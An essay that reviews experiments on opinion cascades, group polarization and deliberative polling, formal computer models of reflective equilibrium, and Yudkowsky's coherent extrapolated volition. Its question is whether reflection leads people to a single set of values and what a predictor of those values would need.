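Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019), in *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, randomly assigned 2,271 American Democrats and Republicans to ten "worlds" of about 230 people each. They asked each participant whether they agreed with 20 statements on subjects that might become controversial, such as robot lawyers, licensed jurors and a ban on cryptocurrencies. They had tested the statements in advance to find ones on which people had few settled opinions and the parties hardly differed.

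In eight of the worlds, a statement appeared in blue if Democrats in that world had so far been more likely to agree with it, in red if Republicans had, and in purple if there was no difference. Each answer updated the colour for the next participant. In the other two worlds every statement was purple, so people answered without knowing what anyone else thought.

In the two worlds without influence, the parties didn't differ significantly on any statement. Among people who identified strongly with their party, the average gap between the parties was 29 points in the eight worlds with influence, compared with 10 in the two without. These gaps looked like ordinary partisan disagreements, but their direction varied between worlds. In one world, most Democrats agreed with a statement about students' character and most Republicans disagreed, while in four others it was the other way round. On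 13 of the 20 statements, Democrats were the more favourable party in some worlds and Republicans were in others.

Macy and colleagues also compared the eight worlds two at a time. In 49% of these comparisons, the party more likely to agree was different, about what one would expect if each world had tossed a coin. (This implies reversals on more than 13 statements. Eight worlds form 28 pairs, of which at most 16 can disagree about a statement, so an average of 49% requires reversals on at least 17. The count of 13 presumably leaves out the weakest ones.)

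Which opinions went together also varied from world to world. In one world, people who wanted to ban cryptocurrencies tended to doubt that life will be better in 100 years, and in another they tended to believe it. On average, the correlations between statements in one world explained only 3% of the variation in the correlations in another. Someone in one of these worlds who tried to make their views coherent might have looked for a principle connecting opinions that only chance had put together.

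### How a cascade tips

Suppose a statement appeals equally to both parties. The first Democrat happens to agree with it and the first Republican happens to disagree, so it turns blue. From then on, as long as it stays blue, each Democrat agrees with a probability of 60% and each Republican with a probability of 40%. (In the experiment, 62% of answers matched the majority of the person's own party.)

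After ten more people from each party, the Democrats are ahead by two agreements on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.2. A lead that small can easily disappear, which changes the colour. After 100 more people from each party, the average lead is 20, with a standard deviation of only about 7, so a reversal is unlikely. If the first two people had given the opposite answers, the same process would have made the statement red. Nothing about the statement favours either side, so each world has an even chance of ending up blue, and the chance that all eight end up the same colour is below 1%.

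The data fit this account. The gap between the parties among the first ten people to answer correlated at 0.67 with the gap among everyone who answered later. The gap in the worlds without influence predicted the outcome less well. Macy and colleagues report that correlation as 0.18 in one place and 0.43 in another.

A forecaster who knew the 60% and 40% exactly would be a perfect one-step predictor, but before the first answer could say only that the two outcomes were equally likely. After ten answers, the same forecaster could do much better, because a correlation of 0.67 means that the early answers account for about 45% of the variation in the later ones.

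Macy and colleagues found no sign that the worlds were converging as more people answered, though they can't rule out eventual convergence. In Music Lab, an earlier experiment with separate worlds, people saw how popular each song was before choosing what to download. A later reanalysis found that those worlds were converging on the results of the worlds without influence. Macy and colleagues explain that each download of an unpopular song made it look a little more popular to the next person, which weakened the original signal. To prevent this, their own experiment used colours that showed only which party was ahead, so a lead of one point looked the same as a lead of thirty. Whether separate groups stay apart may therefore depend on how people learn what others think.

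### Agreement within groups and between them

Suppose ten groups of ten people discuss whether eating factory-farmed meat is wrong. In each group, six people start with a confidence of 80 that it is wrong, and four start with a confidence of 20. By the end, the members of each group agree with one another, but six groups have settled on 80 and four on 20.

Everyone within each group now agrees, but the groups have moved apart. They all started with an average of 56, and each is now at either 80 or 20. The variance of opinion across all 100 people is the average variance within groups plus the variance of the group averages. The discussion reduced the first from 864 to 0 and raised the second from 0 to 864. A poll of all 100 people would show no change, since 60 of them are at 80 and 40 at 20 both before and after.

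The result suggests that there are two attractors, and that a group with this mixture of members ends up at 80 about 60% of the time. With only ten groups, that percentage has a standard error of about 15 points. An observer who attended only one discussion would see ten people reason their way to a shared view, and might assume that reflection on the question leads only there.

Researchers would need to study many groups to conclude that a second attractor is unlikely. If one group in ten would settle on the minority view, ten groups would still all agree 35% of the time, and researchers would need 29 groups for a 95% chance of seeing at least one reach the minority view.

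A group can also reach consensus without reaching an endpoint. The six groups might have missed an argument that the four groups found decisive. To check this, researchers could mix people from different groups and have them continue the discussion. If the mixed groups all reached the same view, the earlier disagreement would have been a temporary fork, which confluence allows. If they split again, or if people refused to change their minds, the case for two endpoints would be much stronger.

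### Why discussion can push groups apart

When people who lean the same way discuss a question together, they often end up leaning further in that direction. Psychologists call this *group polarization*, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes it as a law. *On a danger of deliberative democracy* treats it as a reason to worry about deliberation even in some democratic settings, and *The Dark Side of Morality* argues that moral beliefs and moral talk probably contribute to it. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) summarizes two causes that Sunstein and his collaborators identify. One is an unbalanced pool of arguments, since a group that leans one way will mostly think of arguments for that side. The other is social comparison, where people adjust their views to keep up with those around them.

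The first cause can operate even if everyone responds sensibly to every argument. Suppose five people each know three arguments against factory farming and one in its favour, and no two people know the same ones. If each argument shifts a person's log odds by 0.2, they all start out 60% confident that factory farming is wrong. Once they have shared all their arguments, each person has heard 15 against and five in favour, and is 88% confident. A second group with the opposite mixture goes from 40% to 12%, so the gap between the groups grows from 20 percentage points to 76.

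If the two groups then met and exchanged arguments, everyone would have heard 20 on each side and would be at 50%. Unlimited reflection is supposed to include hearing every argument, so it would remove polarization caused by unbalanced arguments. It might not remove polarization caused by social comparison, so the endpoint depends more on the cause of the polarization than on its size. If the meat-eater became stricter because her friends were strict, hearing the other group's arguments might not make her less strict while she still has the same friends.

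### Three people and two minutes

Most discussions include people who disagree, and then the outcome depends on the particular mixture of views. Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues (2019), in *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates*, studied this using answers from 3,288 people at a TEDx event in Buenos Aires and 582 at a TED conference in Vancouver. Participants rated the acceptability of controversial actions, such as an abortion after 20 weeks of pregnancy, from 0 to 10 and said how confident they were. Then they formed groups of three and had two minutes per case to agree on a shared rating, or to record that they couldn't.

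Groups whose members started far apart agreed less often. Among groups with the same range of views, those with someone near the midpoint agreed more often than those in which two people were close together and the third was far away. Agreement was also more likely if the person in the middle was confident and the person with the lowest rating was not. The middle person's view had the most influence on the shared rating. Navajas and colleagues call people who are confident of a moderate view "confident grays" and suggest that they act as mediators.

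In Buenos Aires, participants also gave a second private rating after the discussion. In groups that had agreed, the first rating given by the person at one extreme influenced the second rating given by the person at the other, with a weight of about a third. There was no such influence in groups that hadn't agreed. So the shared ratings probably reflect some real persuasion, although groups that agreed may have contained more persuadable people.

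This doesn't mean the groups were approaching a common view. A group's average rating became more extreme in 41.1% of discussions and less extreme in 42.5%. The moves towards moderation were about 1.5 points, compared with 1.1 for the moves towards the extremes.

The influence of the middle person could even preserve disagreement between groups. Suppose half the people in a crowd say 0, half say 10, and the crowd is divided at random into groups of three. If every group adopted the rating of its middle member, half the groups would agree on 0 and half on 10, so the groups would be as divided as the individuals had been. If every group adopted its average instead, three quarters of them would end up at 3.3 or 6.7. Real groups follow neither rule exactly, and many groups this divided don't agree at all. But a high rate of consensus within groups is possible whether or not the groups are converging,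 so testing whether a thousand groups are converging requires comparing their shared ratings with each other.

### A weekend with the same briefing

Fishkin and colleagues have found larger and more regular changes by giving people more time and controlling the conditions. In a *Deliberative Poll*, a random sample of the public answers a questionnaire, reads balanced briefing materials, discusses the issues in small groups with trained moderators, questions experts from different sides, and answers the questionnaire again. America in One Room, the poll Fishkin and colleagues analysed in 2021, brought 523 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. A control group of 844 people answered the questionnaires but didn't attend.

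The design is meant to weaken both causes of group polarization. An advisory committee whose members hold opposing views checks the materials for balance, and moderators make sure the group discusses the arguments on each side. Nobody has to vote or reach agreement, and the final questionnaires are confidential, so participants have less reason to go along with the majority.

The parties were strongly polarized on 26 of the 47 policy proposals at the start. By the end they were significantly closer, or had moved to the same side, on 19 of these. For example, the share of Republicans who wanted to reduce the number of refugees settling in the United States fell from 65% to 34% over the weekend. Support among Democrats for giving every newborn child a government bond fell from 62% to 21%. The control group's views hardly changed.

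Because both parties heard the same arguments, these results allow a rough estimate of a contraction factor. Averaged over the 26 proposals, the gap between the parties fell from 3.9 points to 3.0 on a scale from 0 to 10, a factor of about 0.77. If every further weekend had the same effect and nothing undid it, the gap would be about one point after five weekends in all. This is only an average between parties, and there were exceptions. On a Green New Deal, a programme of investment in infrastructure and renewable energy, the gap grew from 4.6 points to 5.0.

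The main difficulty for this projection is that most of the average change in opinion faded after people went home. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) combined the 26 answers into scores from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). On immigration, the participants' average score fell by 1.17 points over the weekend, but ten months later it was only 0.34 below where it had started. On the economy, it rose by 0.53, of which only 0.07 remained ten months later. Compared with the control group, participants appear to show no lasting change in policy views. This resembles the return to a personal baseline in surveys that follow individuals for years.

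The participants' voting intentions, however, did differ from the control group's a year later. In October 2020, 59.5% of participants intended to vote for Joe Biden and 31.3% for Donald Trump, compared with 44.6% and 40.8% of the control group. Participants had started out slightly more liberal, so Fishkin and colleagues used the control group to predict how participants would vote given their starting views and backgrounds. The prediction still underestimated Biden's support among participants with moderate views. Fishkin and colleagues suggest that the weekend made participants more politically engaged, since they also followed the campaign more closely and knew more about politics than the control group.

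If that is right, two people with the same policy scores in July 2020 could have responded differently to the campaign that followed, because only one of them had spent a weekend deliberating. The 26 policy questions didn't measure this difference in their states, so a predictor given only those answers would treat the two people alike and miss the one effect of the weekend that seems to have lasted.

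### Influence without argument, and argument with a shared briefing

Each kind of experiment may exaggerate the result it is known for. The people in Macy and colleagues' worlds saw a colour but heard no reasons, had little prior opinion to rely on, and answered each question only once, so nobody reconsidered. The experiment shows that a sequence of people can produce a path-dependent result, but not that one person's reflection would. Similarly, *The emergence of moral alignment within human groups* points out that studies of how people adopt a majority's moral views have largely overlooked the discussions through which they come to agree.

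A second experiment by Macy and colleagues suggests that attention to the issue reduces path dependence. Before giving their opinion, its 2,310 participants had to choose an explanation for their party's position on each statement, then predict which party would agree more, with a $100 prize for the best predictions. Social influence was weaker, and the worlds without influence became a better guide to the outcome (a correlation of 0.69) than the first ten answers (0.42). The experiment changed several things at once, so it wasn't a clean test of reasoning, and the parties still took unpredictable sides on some statements. But the result fits Macy and colleagues' conclusion that outcomes become unpredictable when social influence is stronger than the statement's appeal. Most people already have some view about eating meat, so a cascade would probably affect their answers on that question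 less than their answers about robot lawyers.

Adding arguments wouldn't necessarily remove cascades, though. Once a view is ahead, more people can argue for it, as in the model of public opinion in which the growing side makes its case more often. An early lead could then determine which reasons people hear, as well as which side looks popular.

The Deliberative Polls have the opposite weakness. America in One Room had about 40 small groups, but they all read the same briefing and heard the same experts, so in effect they were one large group. If the briefing had left out an important argument, all the groups would have missed it and moved together for that reason. Persuasion's *Deliberation can save democracy*, an account by members of the team, reports that the parties also moved closer in later projects on climate change and democratic reform. This is evidence that the method reliably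 narrows disagreement, but not that independent groups would reach the same answer to the same question, since the later projects dealt with different questions.

A defender of the polls can reasonably say that reflection ought to work from a full and balanced set of arguments, so a shared briefing is part of what makes the result worth knowing. But the endpoint then depends on who compiles the briefing. Researchers could measure how much the choice of compiler matters by having two committees prepare materials independently and randomly assigning groups to one set or the other. Fishkin and colleagues mention automated moderators for online discussions, which would make it affordable to run hundreds of groups. The groups would also need similar mixtures of opinion at the start, since if individual views have a standard deviation of three points, the averages of random groups of 13 have a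 standard deviation of 0.8 before anyone speaks.

Sharing the arguments doesn't always lead people to agree, either. *A citizens' jury on euthanasia/assisted dying* describes 15 New Zealanders who spent four days considering whether to legalize assisted dying, with detailed information and experts from both sides. They didn't all agree, and their views became firmer and more polarized. Some who had been uncertain or in favour became strongly opposed, while others who had been uncertain or mildly in favour became strongly supportive. One small jury can't show how often this happens, and more time might have changed the result. But an unbalanced pool of arguments can't easily explain the polarization, because everyone had heard both sides.

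### What a predictor of individuals would have to add

A predictor could forecast each answer from the person's own views and the statement, ignoring what other people think. In the cascade example, it would give every Democrat a 50% chance of agreeing, when the true chance is 60% in some worlds and 40% in others. Its average squared error, the usual score, would be 0.25, only about 4% higher than the 0.24 of a predictor that takes the colour into account. But its rollout would show no division between the parties in any world.

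To forecast the outcome, the predictor needs the colour as an input, and each predicted answer has to update the colour shown to the next simulated person. The predictor also needs to know who answers when. In ordinary life this means knowing who talks to whom, which isn't random. *How out-group animosity can shape partisan divisions* notes that demographic differences alone can't explain partisan divisions, and that people's tendency to associate with others like themselves amplifies chance correlations. Even with this information, the predictor would have to run the simulation many times and report how often each outcome occurred.

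A predictor also has to get the strength of conformity right, because a small error can change the number of endpoints. Suppose 60% of a large group favours a view, and after another round of discussion the true share is 60.5%, while the predictor's figure is 59.5%, an error of one percentage point. If the same pattern holds for other majorities, real majorities keep growing until few people are left to convert, so separate groups can end up on opposite sides, while the predicted majorities keep shrinking until every group is evenly split. The simulated people in Proma and colleagues' experiment conformed more than real people, and this opposite error could produce several endpoints where there is only one.

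Forecasting a deliberative poll would require different information: the briefing materials, the composition of each group, and people's opinions and how confident they are in them. Confidence matters because a confident moderate and an unsure one affect a discussion differently. To forecast participants' opinions over the following year, the predictor would also need to account for the friends, news and campaigns they return to.

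A simulation could still correctly predict results across a large number of groups, such as that six in ten will conclude that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong. But if the meat-eater joins one of these groups and adopts its conclusion, her final view depends on who else is in the group and who speaks first. A model of her alone could describe exactly how she would respond to each person there and still not contain that view.

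## Computer simulations of reflective equilibrium

In the group experiments, people's final views depended partly on who else took part. Someone who thinks a question through alone avoids that influence, and philosophers' standard account of how she should reason is called *reflective equilibrium*. As Beisbart and Brun (2024) recount in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, Nelson Goodman first proposed the method to justify rules of inference, and John Rawls later brought it into ethics and named it.

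Suppose the meat-eater thinks eating chicken is fine but killing a dog for its meat is wrong. The principle that it is wrong to kill animals for pleasure explains her judgment about the dog but conflicts with her judgment about chicken. She can change her mind about chicken, or look for another principle, perhaps one about animals that people keep as companions. Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025), in *Reflective equilibrium*, describe the method as going back and forth in this way until judgments and principles fit together. The judgments can be general as well as about particular cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* quotes Rawls as saying that people have considered judgments "at all levels of generality".

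This description leaves open whether she has only one equilibrium. *A couple of quick points about "reflective equilibrium"*, a LessWrong discussion, includes the suggestion that a person might have several, depending on the order in which she considers arguments, or none if her conclusions keep changing. Philosophers argued about these possibilities for decades without a version of the method precise enough to test. In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) supplied one by writing the method as a computer program, which anyone can run from any starting view to count the endpoints.

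### The parts of the model

The program works with a fixed list of sentences on some topic, plus the negation of each. A fixed set of arguments connects them, so accepting some sentences logically requires accepting others. A person's *commitments* are the sentences she accepts. She may have no view on some sentences, and her commitments may have conflicting consequences, but she never accepts both a sentence and its negation. Her *theory* is a consistent set of principles from the same list, and the arguments determine what it implies.

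Three scores measure how good her position is. Each is at most 1, and *n* is the number of sentences, not counting negations.

*Account* measures how well the theory matches her commitments:

*A* = 1 − (*d*/*n*)².

Here *d* is the total penalty. It rises by 1 for each commitment the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and by 0.3 for each sentence the theory settles but she has no view on.

*Systematicity* rewards a theory that implies a lot from few principles:

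*S* = 1 − ((*p* − 1)/*m*)²,

where *p* is the number of principles and *m* is the number of sentences the theory implies, including the principles themselves.

*Faithfulness* measures how much of her starting view she has kept:

*F* = 1 − (*g*/*n*)²,

where *g* is the number of starting commitments that she has dropped or reversed. She can add new commitments at no cost.

Her overall score is a weighted average,

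*Z* = *w*₁*A* + *w*₂*S* + *w*₃*F*,

with weights that add up to 1. The person then alternates between two steps. She first keeps her commitments and switches to the theory that gives the highest *Z*. Then she keeps that theory and switches to the commitments that give the highest *Z*. If several options tie for best, she stays with her current one if it is among them, and otherwise picks one at random. She stops when neither step changes anything.

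This process always reaches a fixed point. She moves only when the new option is strictly better than the old one, so her score rises with every change and she can never return to a position she has left. A finite list of sentences allows only finitely many positions.

### One person's reflection by hand

Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, gives an example small enough to work through on paper. It has four sentences:

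- *Judge*: a judge must not have an innocent person executed to save five hostages from rioters.
- *Switch*: a bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that one person dies instead of five.
- *Push*: a bystander must not push a man in front of the trolley to save five people.
- *Let Die*: one must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone else.

Let Die implies that Judge and Push are true and that Switch is false. Suppose someone initially accepts Judge, Switch and Push and has no view on Let Die. Freivogel's weights are 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness (*F*). In the first step, the person compares theories, and *F* is 1 for all of them because she hasn't changed any commitments yet.

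| Theory | *d* | *A* | *S* | *Z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let Die | 1.3 | 0.894 | 1 | 0.942 |
| Judge, Switch and Push | 0.3 | 0.994 | 0.75 | 0.909 |
| Judge and Switch | 1.3 | 0.894 | 0.889 | 0.903 |
| Switch | 2.3 | 0.669 | 1 | 0.818 |

Let Die gets a penalty of 1 for contradicting her view of Switch and 0.3 for settling a sentence on which she had no view. It still wins because one principle explains two of her three judgments. Listing all three judgments as principles would match her commitments better but would be less systematic.

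In the second step she fits her commitments to Let Die. If she kept her view of Switch, she would score 0.966. If she reverses it, she loses a little faithfulness but matches her theory exactly, and scores 0.994. So she reverses it, and now believes that the bystander must not divert the trolley. No other theory or set of commitments would now score higher, so she has reached a fixed point, the same one that Freivogel reports.

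A second person accepts the same three judgments and also rejects Let Die from the start. The added rejection makes no logical difference. Let Die implies that Switch is false, so anyone who accepts Switch has to reject Let Die, and the second person has merely noticed this.

For her, though, Let Die contradicts two commitments instead of one, and its score falls to 0.863. Two other theories tie for best at 0.927, one consisting of Judge and Switch, the other of Switch and Push. Suppose she picks Judge and Switch. This theory implies nothing about pushing, so she drops her judgment about pushing, which raises her score to 0.955. With fewer commitments left to explain, she does better with Switch as her only principle (0.959), and better still after dropping Judge from her commitments (0.975). She settles there, accepting Switch, rejecting Let Die, and having no view about the judge or about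 pushing. If she had picked the other theory, she would have dropped Judge first and Push later, and reached the same result.

The random choice therefore did not affect the second person's endpoint, but stating one implication of her views in advance reversed it. Freivogel measures the similarity of two sets of commitments on a scale from 0 to 1. The two people's views start at 0.875 and end at 0.25.

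The second person's endpoint is strange partly because of a known flaw in the model. A theory with a single principle always gets the maximum score for systematicity, even if it implies almost nothing. Freivogel and Cacean (2024) look for a better measure in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, but none of their candidates meets all six of their criteria. A measure that rewarded theories for implying more would favour Let Die, which settles all four sentences, over Switch, which settles two, and the two people might well then agree. The example is therefore better evidence that an endpoint can depend on a detail of the starting point than that it would in this case.

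### A tie that decides the outcome

Random choices don't always cancel out. One of Beisbart and colleagues' examples has seven sentences. The first implies the third, fourth and fifth and rules out the sixth. The second implies the fifth, sixth and seventh and rules out the fourth. Someone starts out accepting the third to the seventh, so the two possible principles, the first and second sentences, fit her view equally well.

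With weights of 0.35, 0.55 and 0.10, two theories tie for best at the first step, one made up of the second and third sentences and the other of the first and seventh. If the agent picks the former, she later drops the third sentence and ends with the second as her only principle. If she picks the latter, she likewise drops the seventh and ends with only the first. The two endpoints have equal scores but give opposite answers on four of the seven sentences. By Newman's lemma, if a process always stops but can reach different endpoints from the same start, then at some point two possible next steps lead to paths that can never rejoin. The tie at the first step is such a point.

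Changing one commitment removes the tie. If she starts out rejecting the sixth sentence instead of accepting it, her view fits the first principle better than the second, and she ends up accepting the first.

### How often reflection finds the best position

A person in the model reaches a fixed point when she can't improve her position by changing only her theory or only her commitments. She might still improve it by changing both at once. Since the model assigns a score to every position, researchers can check how often people in the model stop at a fixed point when a higher-scoring position exists.

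Beisbart and colleagues ran the seven-sentence example from 500 random starting views, and 95% of the fixed points had the highest score available. When they used their four original starting views and varied the weights at random, 88% did.

These results come from one small, tidy set of arguments. Freivogel and Cacean used 200 randomly generated sets of six to nine sentences each, with 20 starting views per set and 36 combinations of weights. They found that about 76% of the original model's fixed points were best positions. They also found that the same start often had several equally good best positions, and that the process could reach only about half of them. This happens to the second person in the trolley example. Accepting Let Die and everything it implies would also have given her 0.975, but no sequence of steps from her starting view leads there.

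The original model may overstate how well people reflect, because at every step the person compares all possible theories or all possible sets of commitments. Goodman described a more piecemeal process, so Freivogel and Cacean tested a version in which the person can change her view of only one sentence at a time. Only 33% of its fixed points were best positions, and the share fell as the list of sentences grew. In another version, they replaced the squares in the three scores with linear functions, because they considered the squares unmotivated. Beisbart and colleagues do give a reason for squaring in the account score: a small mismatch between theory and commitments should hardly matter, while a large one should. With full comparisons, the linear functions made little difference to the overall rate, which was 73%. With piecemeal changes, they raised the rate to 45%.

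The number of different fixed points that a starting view can lead to depends heavily on the weights. In the original model, the average is one or two if account has at least half the weight, but 17 if systematicity has a weight of 0.8 and the other two have 0.1 each. The flaw in the measure of systematicity probably contributes to the high average, because it gives all single-principle theories the same systematicity score, which has the most weight in this case.

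No fact about reflection shows which weights are right. Beisbart and colleagues consider three possibilities: the method might require particular weights, the weights might depend on the topic, or each person might be free to choose her own. If people choose their own, two of them could start with the same views, know the same arguments, make no mistakes and still end up disagreeing.

### Whether different people end up agreeing

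Critics of reflective equilibrium have long complained that it lets people with different starting views justify different conclusions, and some say it lets them justify anything. Freivogel tested these complaints with 13,000 random sets of arguments about seven sentences, giving each set two random starting views. He counted an endpoint only if it had the highest available score and its theory implied all of the person's commitments and nothing else. About half of the 26,000 starting views led to at least one such endpoint.

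Of these starts, 77% led to exactly one endpoint, so a person's starting view usually determined where she ended up. In the other 23%, random choices could lead her to different endpoints. Among the 2,444 pairs in which both people had a single endpoint, they reached the same one only 27% of the time.

Freivogel also used two weaker tests of agreement. In one, two people's views are *compatible* if someone could hold both sets at once without contradiction. The share of compatible pairs rose from 7% at the start to 31% at the end. This rise probably overstates how well reflection produces agreement. Someone whose own views are inconsistent is incompatible with everyone, and random starting views are often inconsistent. In Freivogel and Cacean's similar simulations, about 45% were, so around 70% of random pairs would include at least one inconsistent person. Much of the rise may therefore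 come from people resolving their own contradictions.

The similarity score doesn't have this problem, and it rose less, from an average of 0.46 to 0.57. People who started out more alike also tended to end up more alike. So the model isn't chaotic in general, but it doesn't bring every pair of people closer together, since the two people in the trolley example moved far apart.

To test whether reflection could lead to any view at all, Freivogel ran the model on 30 sets of arguments, starting from all 2,186 possible views for each. The typical set had only 22 different endpoints, so reflection ruled out most combinations of views. But it didn't rule out any single opinion, because in all 30 sets every sentence was part of some endpoint, and so was its negation. If one of the seven sentences were "eating factory-farmed meat is wrong", some people would end up accepting it and others rejecting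 it, each with a position that the model rates as the best available to them.

Giving systematicity more weight seems to make people agree more, because it leaves fewer theories worth considering. When Freivogel raised its weight to 0.55, the typical number of endpoints fell to 16, and pairs with single endpoints agreed 34% of the time. At a weight of 0.10, the typical number was 55 and such pairs agreed 15% of the time. This is consistent with the finding that one start can have 17 fixed points when systematicity dominates, because that finding used a much more extreme weight and included fixed points that Freivogel's stricter standard would exclude.

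*Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) uses a different model and reaches a less hopeful conclusion. Each person in the model is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. But Baumgaertner and Lassiter found it "surprisingly difficult" to get a community to converge on a small number of equilibria, even after trying many constraints on how people deliberate.

Freivogel answers the worry about disagreement by arguing that real people wouldn't stop where the model does. Someone who learns that others have reflected carefully and reached the opposite view has a new reason to reconsider, and the people in the model never learn this. That is a fair point about real reflection, but the experiments on groups suggest that contact can move people's views further apart as well as closer together. Simulations in which people respond to each other's endpoints would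 help show which happens under this rule.

### What a predictor of the model would need

A one-step predictor that had learned the rule perfectly would need to know a person's initial commitments at every step, as well as her current commitments and theory. Faithfulness depends on how closely her current commitments match her initial ones, so two people who now hold the same commitments and theory can take different next steps if they started with different commitments.

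Running such a predictor forward gives the endpoint, usually after a few steps. Freivogel and Cacean found that people in the original model often change their commitments only once before settling. Most of the reflection happens within each step, which searches through every possible set of commitments or every possible theory. Predicting the next step therefore seems almost the same as predicting the endpoint, but no one searches nearly that much on hearing a friend's reply about factory farms. The piecemeal version is closer to how someone responds to one argument, and it takes more steps to settle, with the number growing as sentences are added.

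Even if the meat-eater is trying to maximize *Z*, a predictor that has learned *Z* often can't find her endpoint by looking for the position with the highest score. This is true even with the original model and exact weights. About a quarter of the fixed points aren't best positions. And in 62% of Freivogel and Cacean's cases there was more than one best position, so knowing *Z* would give only a list of candidates. To find out which of them she can reach, the predictor has to follow her steps.

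Even a rollout gives only probabilities if there are ties. In the seven-sentence example, a perfect predictor would give each endpoint a 50% chance before the first step and would be certain of the endpoint after it. Making a better prediction before the first step would require knowing how the person breaks ties. The model uses a random draw, which for a real person might stand for her mood or which case she read first. The philosophers whose view of double effect depended on the order of two trolley cases may have faced such a tie.

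A predictor with slightly wrong weights would make a different kind of mistake, because an error of 0.01 can be enough to predict the opposite endpoint. In the first trolley example, faithfulness has a weight of 0.10. If account has a weight of 0.64 and systematicity 0.26, the person ends up accepting Let Die, as before. If account has 0.65 and systematicity 0.25, she prefers the theory that just lists her three judgments, so she keeps all of them, including Switch, and rejects Let Die.

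But such errors are harmless for most people. Beisbart and colleagues prove that if two sets of weights lead to the same steps without any ties, every set between them does too. The possible weights therefore divide into regions, and a predictor whose weights are in the same region as the person's makes no mistakes, however long the rollout. As with the two-attractor rule, a small error matters only near a boundary.

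### New arguments and new concepts

All these results depend on a fixed list of sentences and arguments. When real people reflect, they think of cases nobody has described before, notice connections they had missed, and invent concepts. The doctrine of double effect and the concept of factory farming were both new ideas once. A critic can therefore say that the model shows how someone would tidy up the views she already has, but that the most important changes in moral opinion come from ideas that weren't on the list.

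A small calculation shows that adding one claim to the list a person considers can change where her reflection ends. Without Let Die, the trolley example contains only Judge, Switch and Push, with no arguments connecting them. With Freivogel's weights, a person who starts out accepting all three ends up keeping just one, chosen at random, because the flawed measure of systematicity gives her a higher score for having a single principle. Once someone thinks of Let Die and adds it to the list, the same person has exactly one endpoint, in which she accepts Let Die and reverses her view of Switch. A predictor that was perfect for the shorter list would have given that endpoint zero probability.

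Beisbart and colleagues built their model to show that reflective equilibrium is a consistent idea that can be stated exactly. They argue that the model's simplifications don't undermine this aim as long as someone could add the missing features or reinterpret the model to include them. For example, they say the list of arguments can already include ones that rely on background theories, such as a scientific account of what chickens feel. They could also weight commitments by how strongly a person holds them.

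That reply works for their purpose, but it doesn't help much with forecasting. One could extend the model by adding new sentences each time the person settles and running it again. The proof that she always reaches a fixed point would then apply to each run but not to the whole series, because it requires a finite number of positions. She might still settle permanently if, say, new ideas became rarer or stopped affecting her main principles. But that would depend on which new ideas she had, which the adjustment rule doesn't predict.

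Larger lists also make the calculations much harder. Freivogel and Cacean note that one philosopher's reconstruction of a famous article on the trolley problem has 25 sentences, which allow about 850 billion possible sets of commitments at each step. The piecemeal version could handle lists of that length, but it found the best position less often with nine sentences than with six. Freivogel and Cacean say that their results provide no solid basis for extrapolating to longer lists, and a list of what bears on whether to eat meat would surely have more than nine sentences.

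## Idealized values under different procedures of reflection

People who want an AI to act on what the meat-eater would value on reflection usually mean what she would value if she had all the relevant facts, far more time and perhaps a better mind. That is a much larger change than tidying up her current views. Nobody will ever observe that version of her, so a predictor would have to model how her reflection would proceed, and it could proceed in many ways.

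### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky begins *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* with Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. His *decision* is box A, while his *volition*, the choice he would make if he knew where the diamond was, is box B. His volition is easy to work out because his goal stays the same and he only has to learn one fact.

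Yudkowsky then asks what Fred, a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, would want the code of a powerful AI to be. To answer, Fred would need years of education, and he would have to answer moral questions that he doesn't yet know how to ask. The different people Fred could become would probably write different AIs. But some of today's Fred's wishes apply to the AI. He wouldn't want it to fill the solar system with paperclips, even though he doesn't know what a paperclip is.

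*Coherent extrapolated volition*, or CEV, extends this idea to everyone. An AI would estimate what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. It would act only where these extrapolated wishes agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the proposal, adds that people would have considered all the arguments and know themselves perfectly. Nearly everyone might then agree that they don't want an AI to turn them into paperclips, even if they disagreed about much else.

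Yudkowsky proposes three rough measures of what can go wrong. *Spread* is how unpredictable someone's volition is. If chance events determine whether the meat-eater becomes a vegetarian, her volition has a large spread even for a perfect predictor. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when someone wouldn't want a banana if he had one but would complain if he didn't. An assistant that followed his every wish would keep giving him the banana and taking it away. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as she is now. She might accept it at once, accept it only after years of education, or never be able to understand it.

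A forecast that she will end up at 80 out of 100 leaves out spread, muddle and distance, all of which Yudkowsky thinks should affect what the AI does. If spread and muddle are too great, the AI should ask a programmer or shut down instead of guessing. Distance should weaken "do this" much more than "don't do that". Suppose people's remote future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive could follow. That may be no reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but it is a reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. In a passage added during revision, he mostly moves the rules about how much agreement an action needs out of the AI's starting design, because they could make a flawed design too hard to replace.

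### Values that nobody can hold fixed

CEV is a plan for an AI, but it resembles a position in moral philosophy called *idealizing subjectivism*. On this view, something is valuable for a person because an idealized version of her would value it. This explains how she can be mistaken about what to value, even if there are no moral facts independent of what people think. If she buys eggs because she believes the hens live outdoors, and they don't, she is making a mistake by her own standards.

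Correcting that mistake is like finding Fred's diamond, because it changes one of her beliefs but not her goal. The same approach would work for a robot whose program has a slot containing its goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible. Engineers could give the robot more knowledge and a faster processor, then check that the goal was still there. But they wouldn't need to idealize the robot in this way to learn what it values, because they could read the slot.

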